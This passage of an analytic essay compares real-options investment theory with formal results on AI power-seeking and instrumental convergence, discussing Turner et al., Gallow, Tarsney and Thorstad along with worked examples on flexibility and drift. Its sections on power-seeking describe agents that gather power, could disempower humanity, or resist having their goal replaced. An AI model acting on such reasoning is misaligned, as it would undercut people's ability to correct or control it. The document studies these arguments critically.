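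The design reduces the problem of bad news because it measures how strongly investment responds to demand, rather than how much firms invest overall. Poor prospects would lower investment, but they would not obviously weaken its response to a given rise in sales. Other explanations remain possible. For example, lenders may be wary of a company with a volatile share price, which would then struggle to expand quickly even if its managers saw no value in waiting.

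The study tests timing over a short period and provides only indirect evidence about thresholds. A slower response in the first year might mean that firms postponed investments or abandoned them. Theory does not settle how uncertainty affects how much capital firms hold in the long run, and empirical studies had not agreed on even the direction of the effect.

### Learning the threshold in a laboratory

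An experimenter can set volatility directly, so its effects aren't confused with those of bad news. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) had people play a version of the standard investment problem. The 2007 draft, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, gives the details.

The participants were 69 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who each played 80 rounds for money. At the start of each round, a project's value equaled its cost. The value then rose or fell by a fixed percentage about five times a second, with a slightly better than even chance of rising. A participant could invest at any moment and earn the difference between value and cost. The opportunity could also expire at any moment, and a participant who had not invested by then earned nothing. This risk took the place of a discount rate, much as the hazard λ adds to the discount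 rate in the standard model.

The optimal rule is to invest when the value exceeds the cost by a certain premium, equal to V*/I − 1. Oprea and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four treatments with different premiums:

| Treatment | Size of each move | Chance of expiry per move | Optimal premium | Average premium, rounds 1–20 | Average premium, rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
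| Low | 1.55% | 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium A | 1.55% | 0.3% | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Medium B | 3% | 0.7% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| High | 3% | 0.3% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The averages include a correction for missing data. In 56% of rounds, the opportunity expired before the participant invested, so the experimenters never saw the premium the participant was waiting for. People who held out for high premiums lost more rounds this way, so a simple average of the observed premiums would have made participants look more impatient than they were. To correct for this, Oprea and colleagues used a method from medical research, where patients may leave a trial before researchers know how long they survive.

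Participants required higher premiums in the treatments where the optimal premium was higher, but in every treatment except Low they began by investing much too early. With practice, participants in the High treatment closed most of the gap between their premiums and the optimum. In the two Medium treatments, the average premium in the last 20 rounds was still only about three-quarters to four-fifths of the optimum.

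Across the four treatments, higher volatility should have raised the premium by an average of 0.32, but it raised it by 0.22, about 70% as much. Participants' response to the risk of expiry was also too small, at about two-thirds of what it should have been. The experiment supports the prediction that people raise their threshold when volatility is higher, but participants raised it too little.

Probably none of the students calculated the optimal rule. Instead, they seem to have raised the premium after investing too early and lowered it after missing a profitable opportunity. On average, they reacted more strongly to a missed opportunity than to an equally costly early investment, although the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, this imbalance brought people closer to the optimum than equal reactions would have, except in the Low treatment.

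In the High treatment, the average premium approached the optimum, but many participants' individual premiums did not. The standard deviation of individual premiums rose from 0.21 in the first 20 rounds to 0.82 in the last 20. Waiting for too high a premium cost participants little in that treatment, so they had only a weak signal that they were making a mistake.

The conditions for learning were otherwise unusually good. The experimenters told participants the size and probability of each move and the risk of expiry, and kept these the same for all 80 rounds. A company that builds a plant once a decade has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, and its market's volatility may have changed by the time it builds the next one.

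## What "keeping options open" means in power-seeking theorems

A firm keeps its option to invest open by not investing yet. AI risk researchers use "keeping options open" to describe an agent that moves towards states from which it can still achieve many things. Their interest comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for almost any goal. If that is right, people could predict that an AI agent would seek power even if they didn't know its goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this claim for agents in Markov decision processes (MDPs).

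In both the power-seeking theorem and real-options theory, having options is an advantage and irreversible steps are important. But in the theorem, the uncertainty is someone else's rather than the agent's, so it does not follow that a more volatile environment makes an agent more inclined to keep its options open.

### The left-or-right example

An agent starts in a central state with three possible moves. One leads to a terminal state, where the agent must remain forever. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, and the agent cannot come back from either. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. From the entrance, the agent can go to the upper or lower state and then move between them. In the right room it can also stay in either of these states indefinitely, but in the left room it can stay only in the lower one.

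The right room therefore offers everything the left room does and a little more. Turner and colleagues make this precise by listing, for each policy, how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. An agent that goes left has four possible visit patterns, and one that goes right has six. Swapping each left-hand state with its right-hand counterpart turns the four left-hand patterns into four of the six right-hand ones, so the right-hand set "contains a copy" of the left-hand set.

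A reward function gives each state a number. Shuffling the same numbers among the states produces a family of reward functions, which Turner and colleagues call an orbit. Their claim about "most" reward functions is a claim about every orbit. Going right is optimal for most reward functions if, within each orbit, the cases in which only right is optimal are at least as numerous as the cases in which only left is. (When both or neither are optimal, the case counts for neither side.)

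One orbit consists of the reward functions that assign 0 to one state and 1 to every other. It has eight members, one for each state. Right is better than left if the zero falls on the left entrance or the lower left state, and left is better if it falls on the right entrance. The two are equally good in the other five cases, so right is better under two of the reward functions and left under one. If the reward functions instead assign 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, each direction is better under three.

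The proof uses the same swap. Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms gives another member of the orbit that makes right strictly better. Each reward function that favors left has its own counterpart that favors right, so at least as many favor right as favor left. Proposition 6.9 extends this to any MDP in which one action's set of visit patterns contains a copy of another's, provided that the agent reaches the states in question only by starting with one of those two actions. The result holds at every discount factor, but it does not give the margin, which can be zero in some orbits.

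### How POWER measures a state

Proposition 6.9 also compares the states to which the two actions lead. Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in s, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s. E averages over an assumed distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front converts the remaining total into an amount per step.

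Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The terminal state has a POWER of 0.50, the average of a single draw. The lower right state has a POWER of 0.67, because the agent can settle in the better of two states and the larger of two draws averages two-thirds. The lower left state has a POWER of 0.59, because an agent that prefers the upper state can be there only every other step.

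These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the agent's reward function is certain to give reward only in the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare POWER across orbits too. Under the conditions of Proposition 6.9, going right leads to at least as much POWER as going left for most distributions.

An action that seeks POWER can still be suboptimal for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a few with large payoffs can raise it, but counting how many reward functions favor each action gives them all equal weight. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

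Irreversibility matters here as it does for a firm. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent's POWER changes little when it makes a move it can undo in one step.

Proposition 6.9 requires a symmetry that is rare in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues prove a more widely applicable result for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. These agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run patterns. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, because death leads to one final screen and survival leads to thousands of other places where the agent could settle. The results cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable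 MDPs, although Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize.

### Whose uncertainty it is

POWER is the average, over reward functions, of the best outcome for each one. A firm that waits for news does a similar calculation, averaging the payoff from its best decision at each possible price.

The firm calculates this average for its own use because it does not yet know the price. The agent in the theorem doesn't need the average, because it knows its reward function and the transition probabilities from the start and picks the best policy. If transitions are random, the agent sees which state it reaches, but it learns nothing new about either. The average reflects the uncertainty of an observer who does not know which reward function the agent has.

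Turner and colleagues introduce the probabilities over reward functions as the beliefs of someone predicting the agent, and point out that their results also hold when that person knows the reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, instead describes these probabilities as the agent's own.

| | Real-options theory | Power-seeking theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is uncertain | The investor | An observer of the agent |
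| About what | The future value of the investor's own project | Which reward function the agent has |
| When it resolves | While the investor waits, before it commits | Never within the model; the agent knew all along |
| What is irreversible | Spending the cost of the project | Entering a room or a terminal state |
| What keeps options open | Not committing yet | Moving to where more is reachable |
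| Effect of a wider spread | A higher threshold, other things equal | Higher POWER in states with a choice, but no change in any agent's action |

The last row holds because stretching all of an agent's rewards in the same proportion doesn't change how the agent ranks policies in an MDP. Suppose the observer doubles the spread of possible rewards around their average, so that they run from −0.5 to 1.5. The POWER of the lower right state rises from 0.67 to 0.83 and that of the terminal state stays at 0.50, but exactly as many agents go right as before.

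An MDP can represent a volatile price. The widget factory example becomes an MDP with five states: the start, a factory at a high or low price, and an empty site at a high or low price. A firm that builds owns a factory at whichever price comes up. A firm that waits sees the price and can then build or leave the site empty. If we convert the $800 cost into a yearly charge of $72.73, a factory earns $27.27 a year, plus or minus the spread s, and an empty site earns nothing. If earnings begin a year after the decision to build, the firm should still wait only when s exceeds about $32.7.

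Proposition 6.9 applies to this MDP, because a firm that waits and never builds passes through the empty-site states just as a firm that builds passes through the factory states. Most reward functions therefore favour waiting, in the weak sense of "most". Shuffling the payments among the five states gives 20 reward functions, of which the firm's own is one:

| Spread s | The firm's best choice | Reward functions favouring waiting | Reward functions favouring building |
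|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Build | 12 | 8 |
| $30 | Build | 10 | 10 |
| $50 | Wait | 12 | 8 |
| $80 | Wait | 12 | 8 |

The firm's decision changes as the price becomes more volatile, but the count shows no matching trend. Most of the 20 reward functions don't describe a factory business. One, for example, rewards having an empty site when the price is low. The count therefore reflects how the choices are laid out, not how much the firm gains from news.

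For volatility to matter in the way real-options theory describes, the agent itself must be uncertain. Rewards or transitions have to be capable of changing, the agent has to expect this, and it has to see the change while it can still respond. Suppose an agent does not know what each state will pay and will find out on reaching the next one. Before it moves, it values a state s at

E[R(s)] + [γ/(1 − γ)] × POWER(s).

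The agent now uses the observer's average in its own decision. With γ at 0.9 and the uniform rewards used above, it would give up to 1.5 units of reward to arrive in the lower right state instead of the terminal one. If the spread doubles, it would give up to 3. This increase corresponds to the effect of a higher σ, and it occurs only because the agent expects to learn something and then act on it.

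The change must also matter for the agent's existing goal. An agent may be unsure which investments will make money next year but certain that it wants money. If it expects somebody to replace its goal, it has a reason to prevent that, and it need not care how well the new goal would be achieved.

### More choices and less chance

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies agents with random desires using decision theory instead of MDPs. He supposes that an agent's desire for each possible outcome is an independent draw from the same bell curve, and asks which choices a rational agent is likely to make. The agent is equally likely to choose either of two simple acts, but when it has three or more to choose from, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

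This happens because the expected utility of a certain outcome is one random draw, while that of an uncertain act is an average of several draws, and averages vary less. An act whose expected utility varies more is more likely to rank either first or last. Gallow measures how concentrated an act's outcomes are by the square root of the sum of their squared probabilities, which is 1 for a certain outcome and ½ for four equally likely ones. The effect can be small. In one of his examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

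He also finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. In his example, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, today's has a one-in-five chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits with 80% probability. This holds whether it makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, or works backwards from what it expects to choose later.

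Gallow treats these biases separately, but under his assumptions they can conflict. Suppose an agent can take either of two known prizes today, or wait and choose between two others tomorrow. If it knows what all four are, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits half the time. If instead each of tomorrow's choices could lead to any one of a great many outcomes, all equally likely, the agent expects an average result from either choice, whatever its desires. It then waits only if both of today's prizes are below average, which has a probability of 25%. It takes each of today's prizes with a probability of 37.5%.

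The result changes again if chance operates before tomorrow's choice instead of after it. Suppose one of many possible pairs of prizes will come up tomorrow, and the agent will see the pair before choosing. It can then expect to get the better of the two, which is worth about 0.56 standard deviations more than an average prize. It waits about 51% of the time. Both versions have the same unpredictability and the same number of later choices. Unpredictability makes waiting more attractive only when the agent gets the news in time to use it, unlike the firm that had to choose without seeing next year's price.

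A bias towards further choices is also different from caution. Gallow imagines an agent choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. If the agent plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things equal, an agent with random desires will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic by default.

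### How far the theorems predict behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence claim in a more general setting. His agents face a finite decision tree and care only about its final outcomes, rather than a discounted stream of rewards. A plan gives each outcome some probability, and an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of these probability distributions.

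If one branch of the tree offers every distribution that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first branch. If that branch extends the range of distributions in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent would also accept some small risk to reach that branch, so its preference isn't limited to breaking ties.

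Tarsney's treatment of information comes closest to real-options theory. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so the information never removes any distribution from its range and may add some. But this argument depends largely on the information being free. A firm usually has to wait for information, and it can lose more by waiting than it gains from what it learns. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their goals will not change.

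He then proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 0.92 from the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest gets 0.11 and 0.25. The two agents prefer different branches, so an observer needs to know something about an agent's goals to predict which one it will choose.

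This limits what the theorems can predict, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney himself replies that the limit matters less for an agent that could gain almost absolute power. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is attractive under almost any goal, so no fine ranking is necessary. If an agent can gain only modest power, at considerable risk and among many rivals, the theorems are much less informative. The reply is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on what opportunities AI agents will have, which we can't determine from the mathematics.

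Thorstad objects to predicting how agents will behave from a count of the goals that power would serve. An agent may not pursue power even if it would help the agent reach its goal, because doing so may conflict with its other aims. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own projects, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it. The argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe requires the stronger claim that many kinds of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

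He also doubts that shuffled reward functions reveal much about any actual agent. A person who helps an old lady across the street could in principle have had the opposite values and robbed her, but that does not mean the robbery nearly happened. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make the person more dangerous. Similarly, an AI agent's training might make some goals far more likely than others.

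In Thorstad's Dreamland example, designers replace the terminal state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could answer that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but anyone who accepts it can no longer claim that the number of reachable states predicts what the agent will do.

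The theorem is best defended as a starting point for someone who knows very little. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some members of an orbit are likelier than others, but they add that it may still be hard to find reward functions that do not reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of such tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough for concern, so the argument for caution does not require a confident prediction. These are reasons not to dismiss the theorem entirely, but they do not answer Thorstad's main point, because turning a count of reward functions into a probability requires evidence about which goals training produces.

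### Optionality under deep uncertainty

Some writers on AI alignment make a broader, informal argument that an advanced agent has reason to preserve "optionality", the range of futures still open to it, because it cannot foresee its future abilities, environment or values. They infer that it would avoid irreversible actions and protect humans and other independent agents as sources of novelty it could not produce alone. On this view, developers might not have to specify human values exactly, because restraint would be in the agent's own interest.

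In this argument the agent is uncertain, so the argument is closer to real-options theory than to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The theorem cannot support it, because an agent that knows its reward and the rules has no unknown needs to provide for. Real-options theory supports it only if the agent expects to learn something relevant before it commits, and if the expected benefit exceeds what it loses by delaying. The informal version tends to omit these conditions. The claim that early commitment is almost always a mistake fails even for the widget factory, where the firm should build at once if next year's price will be either $120 or $80.

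"Deep" uncertainty, in which an agent cannot assign probabilities, also differs from high volatility, and it can either hasten or delay a firm's investment. Uncertainty about future values doesn't reliably support the argument either. Gallow finds that agents with random desires are often more likely to preserve those desires than to change them, so an agent that expects its values to shift might try to prevent the change.

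Without a measure of optionality, the argument gives little guidance about actions that open some futures and close others. Tarsney's result suggests that no single measure would predict the preferences of agents with unknown goals. Some agents may want insurance against the worst outcome, while others may prefer a better chance of the best.

An agent has reason to keep its own options open, so the argument that it would protect humans needs a further premise. Humans might give it useful ideas, or they might restrict what it can do. Gallow points out that the agent could face fewer choices in a future without people, since other decision-makers tend to force more decisions. Whether the agent would protect others' options for the sake of its own therefore depends on its goals and circumstances, which the optionality argument was supposed to avoid having to specify.

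## When a drifting environment strengthens an agent's case for flexibility

If an agent knows what it wants but expects that the best way to get it will keep changing, it has its own reason to stay flexible, as a firm does. A small example shows how strong that reason is.

In each step, one of the agent's two branches gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, depending on the state of the environment. At the end of each step the state flips with probability q, the switching rate, which runs from 0 (the state never changes) to 0.5 (both states are equally likely in the next step). The agent's discount factor is 0.9. It can commit to one branch permanently and keep all the reward it earns, or it can give up a share k of its reward to stay able to switch. The largest k worth giving up measures the value of flexibility.

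### What the agent should pay

Suppose first that the agent sees the current state before it chooses. If it commits, it picks the branch that is paying now. The chance that the same branch is paying t steps later is ½ + ½(1 − 2q)^t, because each step shrinks the advantage over a coin toss by the factor 1 − 2q. The committed agent can therefore expect

C = Σ 0.9^t × [½ + ½(1 − 2q)^t] = 5 + 5/(1 + 18q).

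An agent that can switch is always on the paying branch and earns 1 a step, or 10 in total, before the fee. The fee is just worth paying when (1 − k) × 10 = C, which gives

k = 9q/(1 + 18q).

This rises with q over its whole range. Letting the agent pay for a while and commit later doesn't change the answer, because the agent faces the same choice at every step. If the fee is worth paying once, it is worth paying for as long as the agent operates.

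Now suppose that the agent sees the state d steps late. Let m = (1 − 2q)^d, which is how much the old news still says about the present. The flexible agent follows the latest state it knows and is on the right branch with probability ½ + ½m, so it earns 5 + 5m in total before the fee. The committed agent also has to choose on old news and earns 5 + 5m/(1 + 18q). Setting the two equal after the fee gives

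k = [18q/(1 + 18q)] × [m/(1 + m)].

The first factor is the share of the benefit of knowing the state that an agent loses by committing. It rises with q, because a commitment goes out of date sooner when the state changes often. The second factor is the share of the flexible agent's income that comes from knowing the state. If it learns the state with a lag, this share falls as q rises, because the agent's information also goes out of date sooner.

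| Switching rate q | Income if committed, state seen at once | Largest fee, state seen at once | Largest fee, one step late | Largest fee, five steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 7.6 | 24% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 32% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 39% | 29% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 42% | 24% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 45% | 0% | 0% |

With a lag of one step, the fee peaks at about 30% when q is 0.155, then falls to zero at q = 0.5. At that point, the previous step's state doesn't help predict the current one, so the agent earns an average of ½ per step whatever it does and should pay nothing for the ability to switch.

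A one-step lag is not unusual, since an agent has one if it learns the state only from its own income, after it has chosen. With longer lags, the fee peaks in environments that change more slowly. With a five-step lag, it is highest at a switching rate of about 0.06, when a state lasts 16 steps on average.

### Which drift acts like volatility

As with the firm's two-state project, the rows with switching differ in how often the state changes but not in how variable the payments are. To vary the size of the changes instead, let the better branch pay ½ + s and the worse one ½ − s. The largest fee becomes

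k = [18q/(1 + 18q)] × [2sm/(1 + 2sm)],

which rises with s at any lag, as long as the news still says something about the present. At q = 0.1, an agent that sees the state at once should pay up to 11% when s is 0.1, 21% when it is 0.25, and 32% when it is 0.5.

Larger changes therefore make flexibility more valuable, much as a higher σ makes the right to invest more valuable. More frequent changes do so only if each state lasts long enough for the agent to notice it and respond. A warehouse robot that discovers a locked door within seconds gains from being able to take another route, even if doors lock and unlock every hour. If the doors locked and unlocked every few seconds, knowing which one was locked a moment ago would help it little.

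"Keeping options open" can mean delaying a commitment or never making one, and frequent change can reduce the value of the first while raising the value of the second. For the firm with the two-state project, the value of waiting peaked at a low switching rate, because the firm eventually had to commit and good times ended sooner when switching was faster. The agent in this example never has to commit, so it gains from every later flip as well as the first.

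### Branches that close

So far, both branches have stayed open to an uncommitted agent. Suppose instead that in each step they have a probability h of closing to any agent that has not committed, as when a supplier stops taking new customers. The flexible agent's income is then worth (1 − k)/(0.1 + 0.9h). At q = 0.1 with the state seen at once, the largest fee worth paying drops from 32% to 20% if h is 2%, and to less than 2% if h is 5%. If h is above 5.3%, the agent should commit even if flexibility is free. The same effect lowers a firm's investment threshold when a rival may take the market.

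Closure matters much less if the hazard only removes the ability to switch, leaving the agent on its current branch with no further fee. The largest fee is then (1 − h) times what it was, so a hazard of 5% reduces it from 32% to 31%. Losing access altogether is the greater danger for an agent, because being forced to commit later is not much worse than committing now.

Both kinds of closure are environment drift in the ordinary sense, and an observer who knew only that the rules were changing could not tell which kind an agent faced. An agent in a market that is closing to newcomers has reason to hurry, no matter how unsure it is which branch will turn out better.

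### Finding out only by acting

In the two-branch example, exactly one branch is paying at any time, so the agent can always tell the state from its income. Often, though, an agent learns about an option only while using it. Suppose one branch pays a steady 0.6 and the other pays 1 or 0, switching between them at rate q. The agent sees the second branch's state only in the steps it spends there. After earning a 0, it can move to the steady branch for good, which is worth 6, or take the steady income for a while and then check the second branch again.

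| Switching rate q | Best time to stay away before looking | Value of being able to return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never return | 0 |
| 0.05 | 8 steps | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 6 steps | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 4 steps | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | Never return | 0 |

Without drift, one bad result is enough reason for the agent to give up on the second branch. With moderate drift, the branch may have improved since then, so it is worth trying again, and the agent should try sooner when the state changes faster. But at a drift rate of 0.4, a branch that has just paid 1 has an expected payoff of only 0.6 on the next step. The steady branch pays at least that much, so the agent gains nothing by checking the second branch again.

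An agent that waited on the steady branch would learn nothing here. Drift gives it a reason to act, and the option it keeps open is to try again. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, proves a general result of this kind. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to pull an "arm" (an option with an unknown reward) or retire for good on a fixed salary. The hidden reward follows a random walk, so each change is permanent, and the agent sees it only through noisy payments. The agent is indifferent between pulling and retiring when the salary equals its current estimate of the reward plus a bonus, which is the option value of what it can learn by pulling.

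Piray proves that the bonus never falls when the hidden reward changes by larger amounts, and never rises when the payments become noisier. Both make the agent less certain, but they have opposite effects on how much a payment can teach it. If the agent's estimate has a variance of P, the hidden reward changes with a variance of v per step and the noise has a variance of n, then the next payment typically moves the estimate by

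(P + v)/√(P + v + n).

With P = 1, n = 1 and no change in the hidden reward, the standard deviation of the change in the estimate is 0.71. Raising the volatility v from 0 to 1 increases it to 1.15, while raising the noise n from 1 to 4 lowers it to 0.45. A payment that may move the estimate a long way is worth more to an agent that can retire, just as a volatile project is worth more to a firm that can decline it. Clear observations can't be worth less than noisy ones, because an agent could always add noise to them and do as well as an agent with noisy observations.

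The theorem covers one arm and a final decision to retire. When an agent has several arms that all keep changing, choosing the one with the highest salary equivalent is no longer guaranteed to be best, and the best policy is generally too hard to compute. The result also depends on changes that last. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows that Thompson sampling, a common method that picks actions by drawing at random from the agent's current beliefs, can do badly in changing environments because it ignores how quickly information loses its use. The paper's alternative puts less effort into gathering information that will soon be out of date. According to Piray, the rewards in the paper tend to return to an average, so old information stops being useful, as it does for a firm when shocks fade.

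### Changes that the agent provokes

The fee formula treats the switching rate as a fact about the environment. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement-learning systems, whose policies are trained by trial and error to collect more reward, should keep learning. It distinguishes outside changes, such as seasons, ageing hardware and new regulations, from changes that an agent causes by its own actions. For example, a system that keeps recommending one sort of video may change what its users like to watch. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the example to chatbots, whose users' preferences and behaviour feed back into the environment.

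Such feedback can make an agent misjudge what flexibility is worth. Suppose the agent stays flexible, sees each state at once, and observes a switching rate of 0.2. The table suggests that flexibility is worth 39%. But if the state flips because the agent keeps changing course, perhaps because customers dislike the disruption, committing might end the flips. The agent would then earn 10 by committing, and flexibility would be worth nothing. If committing only halved the switching rate, flexibility would be worth 32%. The value of flexibility depends on the switching rate the agent would face after committing, which it cannot observe while it stays flexible.

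An opponent can instead raise the value of flexibility. If a rival sees the agent commit and permanently moves the reward to the other branch after the first step, commitment earns only 1. If the agent stays flexible but predictable, the rival can move the reward away from whichever branch it is about to choose. If the agent chooses at random and the rival has to place the reward first, the agent earns an average of ½ per step, or 5 in total, so it should be willing to give up as much as 80% of that reward to remain uncommitted.

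In other cases, commitment works better than flexibility. A car buyer that can prove it will never offer more than the seller's minimum price may get the car for that price, even though it has given up options. A firm facing a market price gains nothing from this tactic, because the price does not depend on the firm's options.

Researchers who study policies that change their own environments call a policy performatively stable if it remains optimal in the MDP that results from its use. Always choosing the left branch is not stable against the rival, because the reward moves to the right branch as soon as the agent adopts that policy. Choosing each branch half of the time is stable, because neither branch is then better than the other. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies mixtures of policies partly because opponents may respond abruptly to small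 policy changes, whereas earlier work had assumed that such changes cause only small changes in the environment.

### Noise that weakens control

Randomness that comes between an agent's choice and the outcome, as when a robot's wheels slip, weakens the agent's control, unlike a price change that a firm sees before deciding. Researchers measure this control with empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) present it in *Empowerment* as a formal version of keeping one's options open, intended to guide an agent that has no specific task.

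Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations, or the most information the agent could send to its own future sensors through its actions. It is measured in bits, and one bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. When outcomes are noisy, *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes it as the logarithm of an effective number of outcomes. Empowerment is zero when the same thing happens whatever the agent does.

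Suppose an agent has two actions that lead to two outcomes, but noise swaps the outcomes with probability p. Its empowerment is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The same noise can be added to the two-branch example by letting each choice of branch go wrong with probability p, including the one choice that a committed agent makes. The fee formula still applies, with m = 1 − 2p, because a choice that misfires costs the agent as much as one based on outdated news. At a switching rate of 0.1, with the state seen at once:

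| Chance p that the action misfires | Empowerment in bits | Effective number of outcomes | Largest fee for flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.14 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Noise makes an environment more uncertain but gives the agent less reason to pay for options, because extra actions are worth little if they don't reliably lead to different results. A misfire rate of 10% nearly halves empowerment but lowers the fee by only three points, because the agent still ends up where it wants nine times out of ten and empowerment doesn't take payoffs into account.

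An agent can also lose its empowerment when it cannot tell apart the states that determine what its actions do, as Salge and colleagues point out. Suppose a lever opens the left door in one state and the right door in the other. An agent that knows the state can choose which door to open and has one bit of empowerment, while an agent with no information about the state has none, because either action is equally likely to open either door. If the agent sees the state one step late, its empowerment falls steadily as the switching rate rises, from 1 bit at q = 0 to 0.53 at 0.1 and zero at 0.5. The largest fee in the two-branch example instead rises and then falls, because more frequent change initially hurts the committed agent more than the flexible one. Empowerment measures only control, so it leaves out what an agent loses by committing.

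*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant told to maximize a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that controls many things the person doesn't care about to one that achieves every goal they might have. For instance, a panel of ten independent lights offers ten bits of empowerment, while a switch between two branches offers only one, even if the switch is all the person needs. In the paper's simulations of random environments, empowerment and a measure of how well people could reach their goals agreed on the best state about half the time. An increase in empowerment is therefore weak evidence that an agent has gained options worth having.

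### What training would teach

All these results describe the best policy for an agent that knows how its environment changes. A trained system follows whatever policy earned reward in training, and training under fixed rules doesn't reward preparing for drift. If the state never flips in training, a committed agent earns 10 and a flexible one earns 10 × (1 − k), so training favours commitment at any positive fee k. Suppose the fee is 10% and the state starts to flip with probability 0.1 after deployment. The trained policy earns 6.8, while a flexible one would have earned 9.

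Training could correct this if it included drift. If the switching rate were zero in half of the training environments and 0.1 in the other half, and the agent could not tell which it was in, committing would earn 8.4 on average against 9 for flexibility. Training would then favour paying the fee, even in the environments where nothing changed. A system's preference for flexibility reflects the variety of its training environments, which may not match the environment where it is used. *Position* adds that not every deployed system needs to keep learning. A fixed policy is enough if the system has the capacity and resources to represent everything its environment does, including how it changes.

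*Metis AI* (2026) applies Dixit and Pindyck's theory to AI systems and argues that systems built to maximize expected utility have a structural bias towards committing too early. This is mistaken as a claim about expected utility. The firm in the widget example maximizes expected value and waits, because its calculation includes the value of choosing later. A system commits too early if it compares only the expected results of acting now, or if its training never penalized early commitment. A designer could in principle correct either fault.

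Reinforcement learning can find the right stopping rule when training matches the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models*, Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu (2026) study a firm that earns a fluctuating profit and can leave the market permanently for a fixed payment. The best rule is to leave when an index of business conditions, which follows geometric Brownian motion, falls to a certain level. A learner that always followed this rule would never find out what happens if it stops earlier or later. They therefore reward the learner for randomizing its exit, and prove that the exit boundary in this modified problem approaches the one in the original problem as the reward shrinks to zero.

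The algorithm runs without being given the trend, the volatility or the profit function. It tests a boundary in a simulator, averages the results of many simulated paths, and adjusts the boundary. In the numerical test, it converged within 10 rounds from one starting rule and in about 20 from another.

That test used a single set of parameters, with a volatility of 0.2, so it does not show how a trained policy responds when volatility changes. Under their formula for the ordinary problem, the firm should leave when the index falls to 3.76 if volatility is 0.2, but wait until it falls to 3.34 if volatility is 0.4 and the other parameters are unchanged. A policy that had learned the 3.76 boundary would leave too early in the more volatile market until it learned from new experience.

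Developers can train language models on stopping problems too. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) trains one to read a sales call as it unfolds and decide at each point whether to wait or quit. The firm specifies the cost of waiting, such as the revenue its salesperson could expect from spending the time on another call. How long the model waits therefore depends on the firm's figure, and an outdated figure would make the model's decisions outdated too.

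### Evidence from language-model agents

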